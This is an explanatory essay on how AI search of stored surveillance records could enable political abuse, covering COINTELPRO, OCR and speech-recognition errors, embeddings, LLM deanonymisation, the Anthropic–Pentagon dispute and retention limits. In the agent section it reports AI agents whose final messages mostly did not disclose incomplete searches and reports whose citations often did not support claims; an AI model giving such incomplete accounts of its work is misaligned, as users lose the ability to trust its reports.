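On the night of 8 March 1971, antiwar activists calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents. They sent copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One memorandum recommended more interviews with New Left activists to spread the idea that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". A routing slip carried the word COINTELPRO, which was then unknown outside the FBI.

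Hoover ended the programme seven weeks later because he feared further exposure. Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, saw the word "COINTELPRO" on the slip and sued for documents that would explain it. He received the first of them in December 1973, more than two years after the programme had ended. It had run for fifteen years, and its discovery had depended on a crime, a lawsuit and surviving records.

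### The reforms of 1974 and 1976

Congress passed the Privacy Act at the end of 1974, before the Church Committee existed. The Watergate scandal and Senate hearings on Army surveillance had built support for it. The Act tells federal agencies to keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary to a lawful task. It lets people see and correct their records and requires agencies to keep an account of many disclosures. It also restricts political files by forbidding agencies to keep records of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech and assembly, unless a statute or the person permits it, or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity.

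That last exception is wide, because the FBI had regarded nearly all its political investigations as authorised. Law enforcement agencies and the CIA may also exempt many of their files from the rights of access and correction, and law enforcement agencies may exempt theirs from the relevance rule. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. Most of its duties apply only to a "system of records", meaning records that an agency actually retrieves by a person's name or another personal identifier, so most of the Act does not cover a collection that officials search only by subject, however many names are in it. This limit made some sense when a name index was the practical way to find a person.

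Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI that took effect on 5 April 1976, three weeks before the committee published its report. A full domestic security investigation now required specific facts suggesting that a person or group was or might be involved in force or violence that broke federal law. The number of open investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to fewer than 700 by the autumn of 1976. GAO later found that the guidelines had significantly changed the scope and control of this work, but only 10 of 319 sampled cases produced advance information about planned violence, helped to solve a related crime or uncovered items apparently intended for criminal use.

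The guidelines governed new investigations far more than old files. Under their retention rule, the FBI would destroy its information and the index references to it, or transfer both to the National Archives, within a set number of years after closing a case. Including the index references was sensible, given what had happened to the cancelled Security Index cards. But the text printed in 1976 left the number of years blank because, according to a note, the department did not yet have the evidence to choose one.

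Congress never passed the general charter for the FBI that the committee had asked for, although in 1978 it required minimization rules for foreign intelligence wiretaps. The limits on domestic investigations therefore remained in guidelines that an attorney general can rewrite without a vote. William French Smith loosened them in 1983, and John Ashcroft did so again in 2002. Michael Mukasey's 2008 version allowed agents to open an "assessment" of a person or group without particular facts pointing to a crime.

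## How AI search works on stored surveillance records

A Stasi or FBI clerk needed a name to begin a search, and could find only what somebody had written on a card. AI software can search every page and recording in an archive, so an official can ask "who criticised the mayor?" without having anyone in mind.

Suppose the police of an imaginary town hold four records that concern a teacher, Elena Marsh:

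- a scanned informer's report from 2019, in which "E. Marsh" calls the town's leader a crook at a parents' meeting
- a recording of a phone call from 2023, in which a woman who doesn't give her name asks a friend to come to the town hall on Friday
- a camera image of the crowd outside the town hall that Friday
- the phone company's log of the call, with both numbers, the time and the length

Nobody has ever opened a file on Marsh. To find her, software has to turn the records into text, make them searchable by meaning, work out which ones concern the same person and put together an answer. It can make mistakes at every stage.

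### Reading the records

Text recognition turns a scanned report into searchable text. Older programs try to identify the characters on the page. Newer ones are vision-language models, which generate text from an image and use the context, so they can often fill in a blurred word correctly.

In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), Gardella, Mariño and colleagues tested both types on 175 pages from the archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The full archive has more than three million pages on microfilm, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies. The best model, Qwen 3.6, got 1.72 per cent of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 11.86 per cent for Tesseract, a traditional program. But Qwen's average error rate was 11.17 per cent, because it failed badly on some pages. Models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating text.

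The models also invented text. They added names to lists and replaced one person's name with another's, usually where the scan was perfectly legible. Most of them produced plausible words for patches with no readable text, despite an instruction to mark such places as illegible. These errors have little effect on the usual error measures, because a swapped name might change ten characters on a page of 2,000, or half a per cent. Gardella and colleagues give examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how common swapped names are. For privacy reasons, they tested only models that could run on their own computers.

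According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best speech recognition systems now have a word error rate of about 4.4 per cent on a standard collection of tests, down from 20 to 30 per cent in 2005. This rate is the number of words the software replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words people spoke.

Much of what police record is harder to transcribe than the test material. In the table below, the first two rows come from the same study. The figure for long recordings is the best result in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which tests 86 systems. The meeting figures cover seven systems in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), and the body-camera figure comes from a sample of only 484 words in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026). *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable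 ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tests three models on police radio.

| Recording | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| English read aloud | about 2% |
| Spontaneous English | 5–12% |
| Long English recordings, such as talks and interviews | 7.3% |
| Meetings with several speakers, clean sound | 30–39% |
| Meetings with several speakers, noisy sound | 36–50% |
| Police body camera | 32% |
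| Baltimore police radio | 48–68% |

A tapped call on a clear line is probably most like the spontaneous speech, and a recording from a hidden microphone in a hotel room is probably most like the meetings. The most common error in the meeting transcripts was leaving words out. A search cannot find a word that is missing from the transcript, so omissions make it miss records more often than they make it return false matches.

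When transcribing the police radio recordings, the model with the lowest error rate often missed "10", "4" and "adam", which are parts of the codes that officers use. Molloy and colleagues could partly correct for this by comparing a sample of the machine transcripts with human ones. This correction improves estimates of how often a word occurs across all the recordings, but it does not identify which recordings contain the word.

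Speech systems also have difficulty with exact details, such as the email and postal addresses an agency needs to connect one record with another. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tests whether 19 systems recover such items exactly. Even the best systems missed at least one item in 31.3 per cent of the segments, and a low word error rate was a poor predictor of success.

If the call from 2023 is in another language, software can translate the transcript, but any transcription errors carry over into the translation. The best system that Srivastav and colleagues tested got only 2.67 per cent of words wrong when transcribing speech read aloud in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. One of the models they tested transcribes English about 3,390 times faster than real time, so a single graphics processor could transcribe a year of continuous speech in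 under three hours.

### Searching by meaning

A model then turns each piece of text into an embedding, and does the same with the official's question. The software compares the two lists of numbers, usually by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

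Here is an example with invented embeddings of three numbers each. Every list has a length of 5.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who criticised the mayor? (the question) | (3, 4, 0) | |
| Marsh called the town's leader a crook. | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| The mayor opened the new swimming pool. | (0, 4, 3) | 0.64 |
| The van needs new tyres. | (0, 0, 5) | 0 |

For the sentence about Marsh, the calculation is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. This sentence ranks first even though it contains neither "mayor" nor "criticised". A search for the word "mayor" would have returned only the sentence about the swimming pool.

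Real embeddings often have between 1,000 and 4,000 numbers, and a single number usually has no meaning that a person could name. Other models produce embeddings of faces, so the same formula can compare a face in the crowd with a photo on a driving licence. Embeddings are derived data, and people can sometimes recover the original text from them, so deleting the report but keeping its embedding may leave much of the report's content recoverable.

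The method has a mathematical limit, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Suppose an archive has *n* records, and for every possible group of *k* records there should be some question that ranks exactly that group at the top, with a gap in similarity of at least 2*γ* to the rest. The embeddings then need at least this many numbers:

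*d* ≥ ln(*n* choose *k*) / ln(1 + 1/*γ*)

This is because each group needs its own question, the embeddings of those questions must lie some distance apart, and only a limited number of them fit into a space with *d* dimensions. For a million records, groups of 1,000 and a *γ* of 0.1, each embedding needs at least 3,296 numbers. The largest embeddings that researchers commonly use have about 4,096, and experiments suggest that the real requirement is well above the minimum.

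Weller and colleagues also built a practical test from 50,000 short invented profiles, each listing things a person likes. Each question took the form "who likes X?" and had two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 per cent of the correct profiles into their top 100 results, while ordinary keyword search was almost perfect. But when the researchers replaced the words in a smaller version of the test with synonyms, keyword search's score fell by 89 per cent and one leading embedding model's fell by 39 per cent.

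This test is deliberately hard, because its answers use nearly every possible pair from the same 46 profiles. Its results are still a good reason to combine the two kinds of search and then have a language model read the best results. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 profiles in full.

### Deciding which records concern the same person

The search has found "E. Marsh", who could be Elena or her brother Edward. Determining whether two records concern the same person is called entity resolution. Software compares names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers and calculates how likely a match is. The Stasi filed surnames by sound, a simple aid to the same task. Here, a list of subscribers might connect the number in the phone log to Elena Marsh, and the log would then connect her to the recorded call.

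Language models can also match records of the same person that share no name or number. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people use their real names, and tried to find the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew the correct matches because the users had publicly linked their two accounts. Before the test, the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

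A language model summarised what each forum user had revealed about themselves, such as their job and interests. For each LinkedIn profile, an embedding search then found the 100 most similar forum accounts. A cheaper model chose the most likely match, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score.

The results are given as precision, the share of reported matches that are right, and recall, the share of true matches that the search finds. With the threshold set for 99 per cent precision, the full method had a recall of 45.1 per cent. Embedding search alone reached 4.4 per cent and an adaptation of a well-known older technique 0.1 per cent, so most of the gain came from having a model read the candidates.

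Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90 per cent precision, it dropped from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 27 per cent with 100 million candidates, but that pool is far larger than any in their data.

In another experiment, they split the comments of 5,000 users of the discussion site Reddit into an older and a newer set, a year apart. They could still match about a third of the users at 99 per cent precision, from a pool of 10,000. In a separate experiment on discussions of films, at 90 per cent precision, they correctly matched 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned at least ten. A retention limit leaves less text to compare, so it may also protect people by making the remaining records harder to link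 to them.

People who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. A more realistic test used partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent with web access tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the transcripts. The researchers judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest.

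### An agent that searches and writes a profile

An agent is a language model that can run searches, read the results and use them to choose the next search. Starting from the question about the mayor, it might find the informer's report, look up "E. Marsh" in a list of residents, get her phone number from that list and find the call in the log. It then writes a profile of Marsh, citing the record behind each statement.

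Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested how much of an archive such agents search by asking three of them to find every document of a certain kind, such as all the medical papers that report kidney injury from a drug. The ten tasks used collections of about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, of which roughly one in twenty was relevant.

The agents were good at judging individual documents. On samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, they scored 93 to 94 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4 per cent when the agents had to search half of each collection. For the two OpenAI agents, recall (the share of relevant documents found) fell from 80 and 84 per cent when they searched a tenth of each collection to 48 and 53 per cent when they searched all of it.

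The OpenAI agents mostly read a small sample, wrote filtering rules and applied them to the rest. In the largest collection, where the task was to find statements that contradicted an accompanying text, GPT-6.1-Sol read only 1.1 per cent of the documents and found 17.7 per cent of the contradictions. Opus 5.5 instead divided the documents among copies of a smaller model and found 79.7 per cent of the contradictions, but 45 per cent of the documents it returned were incorrect matches.

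In 184 of 200 runs, an OpenAI agent's final message did not indicate that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5 acknowledged possible gaps in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned some limitation in another 27. A gap may not matter much to an official who only wants something to use against Marsh, but it could hide the record that would clear her.

The citations can also be wrong. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer questions by searching the web and writing reports with links to their sources. Another model then checked whether each source supported the claim. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, nearly all the links worked, but the sources supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. When the researchers raised the maximum number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79 to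 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These results may be too pessimistic for current systems, because the models are older than those Zhang and colleagues tested and the checker rejected claims when it was uncertain. Measurements also vary widely. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent on one benchmark, while the best system on another reached 65 per cent. All of these tests used public sources, and an agency's archive of transcripts and informers' reports could be harder.

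### Police systems that search without a name

Several police forces already use or are developing tools that do parts of this. Flock, an American company best known for cameras that read number plates, offers police a tool called OS Investigate. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) describes an investigation by the magazine WIRED that found officers could use the tool to search for people by their movements, without starting from a number plate, a name or a crime.

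In Britain, the Metropolitan Police piloted Foundry, a product of the American company Palantir that combines data from different systems. The force's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of using personal data, exposed gaps in governance around surveillance, transparency and staff consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026). Police are also developing tools with Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). The same plans would greatly increase data sharing between forces.

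Smaller American forces are buying similar products. *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* (Firstenberg, 2026) reported in December that many agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area were buying from Peregrine. Critics there fear that its software threatens privacy and could increase racial profiling. Intelligence agencies usually disclose much less about their tools.

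Sarah Hamid of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kugler in *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?* that this could lead to an official asking a single model to find everyone who attended a protest and then show where else those people appear on the city's cameras. A name index cannot be used for that request, and most of the US Privacy Act's duties may not apply to such a search.

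### Repeated errors and false hits

Mistakes can build on each other. Suppose the informer disliked Marsh and made up the remark about the mayor. The agent's profile may then present her hostility to the mayor as a fact, with a citation. Anyone who checks the citation will find the remark in the report. If the text recognition model had misread someone else's name as hers, the checker would have to open the original scan to notice. And if the agency stores the profile, a later search may return both the profile and the report, making the invented remark appear to have two sources.

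An FBI name check began with a request about a particular person, but AI retrieval can turn up an old allegation in answer to a question about something else. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, warned in Kugler's article that flawed statistical patterns in combined data can falsely implicate people.

Even accurate software produces many false hits when it looks for something rare. Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are foreign agents, and the software flags 99 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It produces 990 true hits and about 10,000 false ones, so only 9 per cent of the people it flags are agents. For 90 per cent of the hits to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 91,000.

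Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this. In one task, 3.8 per cent of the clinical notes contained a medical error, but Opus 5.5 told its smaller models to expect errors in about half of them. After two rounds of review, it had found 96.7 per cent of the errors, but about half of the notes it returned contained no error.

An agency can reduce false hits by accepting only the most confident ones, at the price of missing more of its targets. Lermen and colleagues estimated this trade-off for their Reddit users. Let *π* be the share of users who have a matching account at all. Precision is then:

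*π* × *t* / (*π* × *t* + *π* × *w* + (1 − *π*) × *f*)

Here *t* is recall, *w* is the share of users with a match for whom the software picks the wrong account, and *f* is the share of users without a match for whom it picks one anyway. They estimated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the same proportion as the foreign agents, their method could still find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision.

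By their formula, that result requires *f* to be no more than about one in a million. Their test included only 5,000 users without a match, far too few to measure such a small rate. The estimate may be right, but it is much less certain than their results for people who did have a match.

More of the software's hits are correct when a government searches for something common. If one million of the 10 million people have criticised the government, software with the same error rates flags 990,000 of them and 9,000 others, so 99 per cent of its hits are correct. A system that is nearly useless for finding foreign agents could therefore be very good at finding critics.

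## How cheap search changes the risk of political abuse

Governments have often collected more than they could read. If AI retrieval ends that, a government that wants to punish its critics may get real use out of records that nobody used to have time for. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To use files against its opponents, a government needs people to find the relevant records, read them and work out how they fit together.
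2. Those people limit what the government can do, because they cost money and time, and because some of them may refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist.
3. AI retrieval does most of this work cheaply and with few people.
4. The same archive is therefore more dangerous than it was, even if nobody adds a record to it.

The weakest claim is that disloyal readers limit abuse. The Stasi had some 91,000 full-time employees and seems to have found enough willing readers, and it took a burglary by outsiders to expose COINTELPRO. There is much better evidence that lack of money and time limits abuse.

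A small staff makes secrets easier to keep. If each person who knows about an abuse has an independent chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposure is 63 per cent when 1,000 people know and 2 per cent when 20 do. The real *p* is unknown, and in a dictatorship that punishes leaks severely it may be so low that even a large staff stays quiet.

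Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar worry about weapons. He warned in a January 2026 essay that a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to cooperate, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### What it would cost to read the Stasi's files

Coombes (2015), in *Lessons from the Stasi*, argued for Amnesty International that modern agencies could gather far more than the Stasi with a fraction of its manpower. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology extended this argument, which was mainly about collection, to analysis, saying that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical and is now trivial. The ACLU and CDT told a federal appeals court in March that AI can digest in moments what would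 have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. Their brief, which accompanies their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), supports Anthropic in a lawsuit and does not measure the labor saved, but a rough calculation is possible.

The surviving Stasi records fill 111 kilometres of shelves. Office paper is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, so a tightly packed metre would hold about 10,000 sheets, and fewer with folders and loose packing. AI companies charge by the token, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. A typewritten page might come to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if the page is dense or the model processes it as an image.

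The table is based on the assumptions that the model also writes a 50-token index note on each page, at five times the price of reading, and that a human reader works 1,800 hours a year. The model prices are also assumptions, meant to span small and large commercial models.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages per metre | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Pages in the archive | 555 million | 888 million | 1.11 billion |
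| Tokens read per page | 300 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Price per million tokens read | $0.10 | $1 | $10 |
| **Bill for the model** | **$31,000** | **$670,000** | **$19 million** |
| Minutes per page for a human | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Person-years of reading** | **5,100** | **16,400** | **30,800** |

If a reader costs $50,000 a year, human readers would cost about $820 million in the middle case, more than 1,200 times as much as the model. Even if the model's cost is at its highest and humans need only a minute a page, humans would still cost 26 times as much.

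For paper files, though, scanning would cost much more than reading. If one operator can prepare and scan 10,000 pages a day, the middle case takes about 400 person-years, or $20 million at the same wage, which reduces the overall saving to a factor of about 40. The operators would not have to understand the files or know why the government wants them. Emails, phone logs and most other modern records need no scanning.

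The Stasi's whole staff could have read the archive in nine or ten weeks if they had done nothing else, but they would have had to start again for any question their notes did not cover. Software can reread everything for another $670,000, or search the existing embeddings for almost nothing. So the saving is greatest for a new government with questions that the archive's creators never thought of. The answers would include misread names and miss some records, but that may not bother a government that only wants plausible suspects.

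AI retrieval reduces the work of searching an archive much more than the work that follows. Suppose a search picks out 60,000 people, 1 per cent of those in the Stasi's central index. Covert interference against them would take 30,000 person-years if an officer spent half a year on each person. Refusing each of them a passport or a public job would take fewer than six person-years, at ten minutes per refusal. Easier search therefore probably does most to increase the punishments that a government can impose by paperwork.

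### Later rulers and inherited records

People often cite three cases as evidence that records can later be used for purposes their makers didn't intend. None of those records came from political surveillance.

Before the German invasion of May 1940, Dutch municipalities kept a card for every resident that recorded their religion. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Officials could check the new lists against the old cards. The Germans and their helpers killed about three quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. In March 1943 the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's register, destroying about 15 per cent of the records.

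The Dutch case shows that an ordinary administrative register can help a murderous occupier, though not how many of the deaths the register caused. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, emphasise how freely the German police could organise deportations in the Netherlands. A retention limit would not have helped much either, because a population register describes current residents, so the Dutch would have had to leave religion off the cards.

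The U.S. Census Bureau used the 1940 census to tell the Army how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each small area of the West Coast. The Army then forced about 120,000 people, most of them citizens, from their homes and into camps. Congress lifted the legal confidentiality of census records in March 1942. According to 2007 research by William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, in 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

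In this case, the government kept its promise of confidentiality only until it wanted the data. But Franklin Roosevelt was president throughout, so no new ruler inherited the records. The records were also less than two years old in early 1942, so a six-year retention limit would not have deleted any of them. The Army did not need names for most of the removals, because it put up notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry in a district to report.

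The Taliban captured American handheld devices for scanning eyes, fingerprints and faces when they took Afghanistan in August 2021, The Intercept reported at the time. The public evidence doesn't establish how much data they could extract or how many people they found with it. In 2022, German security researchers bought a similar device on eBay. Soldiers had last used it near Kandahar in 2012, and The New York Times reported that it still held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people. Automatic deletion after a year would have emptied it long before the Taliban's victory, if the device could delete records without a network connection.

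These cases support the claim that records can outlast promises about their use, but they provide little evidence about the labour of searching. Religion and ancestry were already entries on a form, so clerks in the 1940s could sort people by them. AI retrieval lets officials sort people in a similar way by an opinion that appears only in a letter or phone call.

### Evidence on AI and autocracy

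*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of protests and other local unrest in China since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial recognition software. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest led police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more of the software in the next quarter.

It is harder to establish whether the software then reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect more trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which the police do not control. When protests happen somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain help to predict whether another area will also have a protest. In areas with one standard deviation more police facial recognition, weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. AI that other departments had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably does not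 just reflect better-run local governments.

High-resolution cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but a one-standard-deviation increase in cameras and facial-recognition software together cut the weather's effect on unrest by about half. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. Both findings fit the labour argument, since the pictures became useful once software could identify the faces, and the police then needed fewer officers on patrol.

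The central estimate is rather uncertain, though, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability. The study examines software that recognises people in public places, which may work mostly by deterring them, so it is not direct evidence about searching ten-year-old files.

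Newer work covers more countries but measures less. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, including Flock's number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese surveillance system. It found features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although the researchers had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. The features included the use of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and users who disregarded the rules for human oversight.

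The comparison of six systems also found risks in fragmented ones, where several bodies share responsibility and nobody clearly answers for the whole. Keeping databases apart, as some propose, can therefore make abuse harder to trace. But the comparison covered only controversial systems with enough public documents in English, so it shows ways AI can help repression, but not how often it does so or how much worse it makes repression.

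### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American military demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), a contract worth $200 million was at stake.

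In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but refused to support it for mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values. His main example was that the government can buy commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these individually harmless records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He wrote that where such surveillance was legal, it was because the law had not caught up with AI.

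Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. He called the demand common sense and said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the military. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract wording made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to PBS's *Anthropic cannot in good conscience accede to Pentagon’s demands, CEO says*.

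Anthropic and the Pentagon may have meant different things by surveillance. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times and The Atlantic, describes a final disagreement over bulk commercial data on Americans, including location data and browsing histories. Michael wanted permission to collect and process this data. A lawyer could argue that doing so is lawful and isn't mass surveillance, but Anthropic regarded it as exactly what it wanted to prevent.

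Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use its models on classified material under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in return for a binding promise not to use them on the commercial data. The Pentagon refused. Section 702 is part of that act, so the offer probably covered archives containing Americans' messages to foreign targets, such as the email from Detroit to Beirut. Anthropic's restriction was therefore narrower than a general ban on searching Americans' communications with AI.

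Thirteen minutes after the deadline, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign companies. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon the same evening. It accepted "all lawful purposes" and kept the right to build in its own technical safeguards.

Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and has so far had opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the government's action was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds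 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as such a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing.

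These rulings concern the blacklisting and do not settle whether the government may use AI to analyse commercial data on Americans. The episode shows that one supplier's refusal does little to protect an archive when another supplier is ready to sign within hours. A government can also run a downloadable model on its own computers without needing a supplier's agreement.

### What is left for a retention limit to do

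Retention limits mainly keep a future hostile government from learning what people said, whom they met and where they went before they had reason to be careful. Such a government cannot go back and record a phone call from three years ago. But critics of the limits can reply that it will collect new records, and these can replace many of the old ones because most people's addresses, jobs, relatives and religions change slowly. After invading the Netherlands, for example, the Germans registered the Dutch Jews within nine months.

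An agency that has to delete its records may still be able to buy the same information. According to a brief by the ACLU and CDT, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It also acknowledged that a search of its American database required only internal approval. Other parts of the military have bought records that can reveal web browsing. If a data broker keeps the same history for ten years, a one-year limit on the agency's copy achieves little. The limit would have to bind brokers too, or the law would have to forbid agencies from buying the data.

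A hostile government can ignore a retention limit, but doing so does not restore records deleted before it took power, as long as the deletion covered backups and derived data.

Whether fresh data matter more than old data depends on the purpose. To arrest somebody tomorrow, the police need to know where she is now. According to the ACLU and CDT, the State Department already uses AI to search social media for people who express "alleged terrorist sympathies". Recent posts may be enough for that. Old records can be better for finding everyone who belonged to a banned party, or something embarrassing about a judge.

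In a simple model, records arrive at a steady rate and the usefulness of each one to a persecutor halves every *h* years. If an archive has run for a long time without a limit, deleting all records older than *R* years removes a share 2^(−*R*/*h*) of its total usefulness to the persecutor.

| Time for usefulness to halve | Usefulness that a one-year limit removes |
| --- | --- |
| Three months | 6% |
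| One year | 50% |
| Ten years | 93% |

Location data for finding a fugitive probably belong near the top of the table, and records of political membership near the bottom. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly records lose their usefulness, and the decline may not be smooth. For example, a forgotten article by a student might become useful only when its author runs for parliament.

A more fundamental objection to retention limits is that courts, parties, newspapers and police officers largely determine whether a government can punish its critics. The Nordic countries keep detailed population registers and remain among the world's freest. A dictatorship can arrest people on a rumour even if its records are poor. A country that had to choose between an independent judiciary and a one-year retention limit should choose the judiciary.

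A retention limit depends on institutions that can make an agency delete what it would prefer to keep, so it does almost nothing in a settled dictatorship. It is most useful in a country whose institutions work now but may fail later. Even a healthy democracy may need it, as the FBI's use of old files for political purposes shows.

The value of a retention limit depends on the chance of a hostile takeover of the government, which nobody can estimate well, and on what investigators lose when old records are deleted. If one country has a 1 per cent chance of such a takeover in the next ten years and another has a 20 per cent chance, the same limit prevents twenty times as much expected harm in the second, assuming the archives are alike. The second country may also find it harder to pass the limit, because the people most likely to abuse the archive may already have a say in the law.

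## EU Court of Justice rulings on keeping everyone's communications data

Since 2014, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has repeatedly ruled that governments may not make phone and internet companies keep all their customers' metadata to fight crime. Many governments still require this. The Court has added exceptions, and some governments now use them to make companies keep almost as much as before.

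In EU law, the metadata in these cases is called traffic and location data. It shows who contacted whom, which internet address a customer was using and which mast a phone connected to.

### Why storage counts even if nobody looks

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that compulsory storage of communications data interferes with the right to private life, even if no official ever opens the records. It held that access by the authorities is a further interference. Either can still be lawful, but the government has to justify the storage and the access separately.

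The Court of Justice set out its reasons more fully in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022). Under the EU's 2002 directive on electronic privacy, companies must erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need them to carry a message or bill for it. An order to keep everyone's data reverses that rule. Taken together, the data can show where people live, where they go and whom they know, and can reveal their politics, religion or health. The Court considers such a profile no less sensitive than the content of messages. It added that storage may deter people from speaking freely, and that a large store carries a risk of abuse and unlawful access.

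Nobody can tell how much a customer's records reveal until someone reads them, and by then the company has already stored them. The Court therefore judges storage by the risk that communications data generally poses, whether or not a particular customer's records turn out to be sensitive. This approach also suits the risk of a future hostile government, because nobody knows today which records such a government would want.

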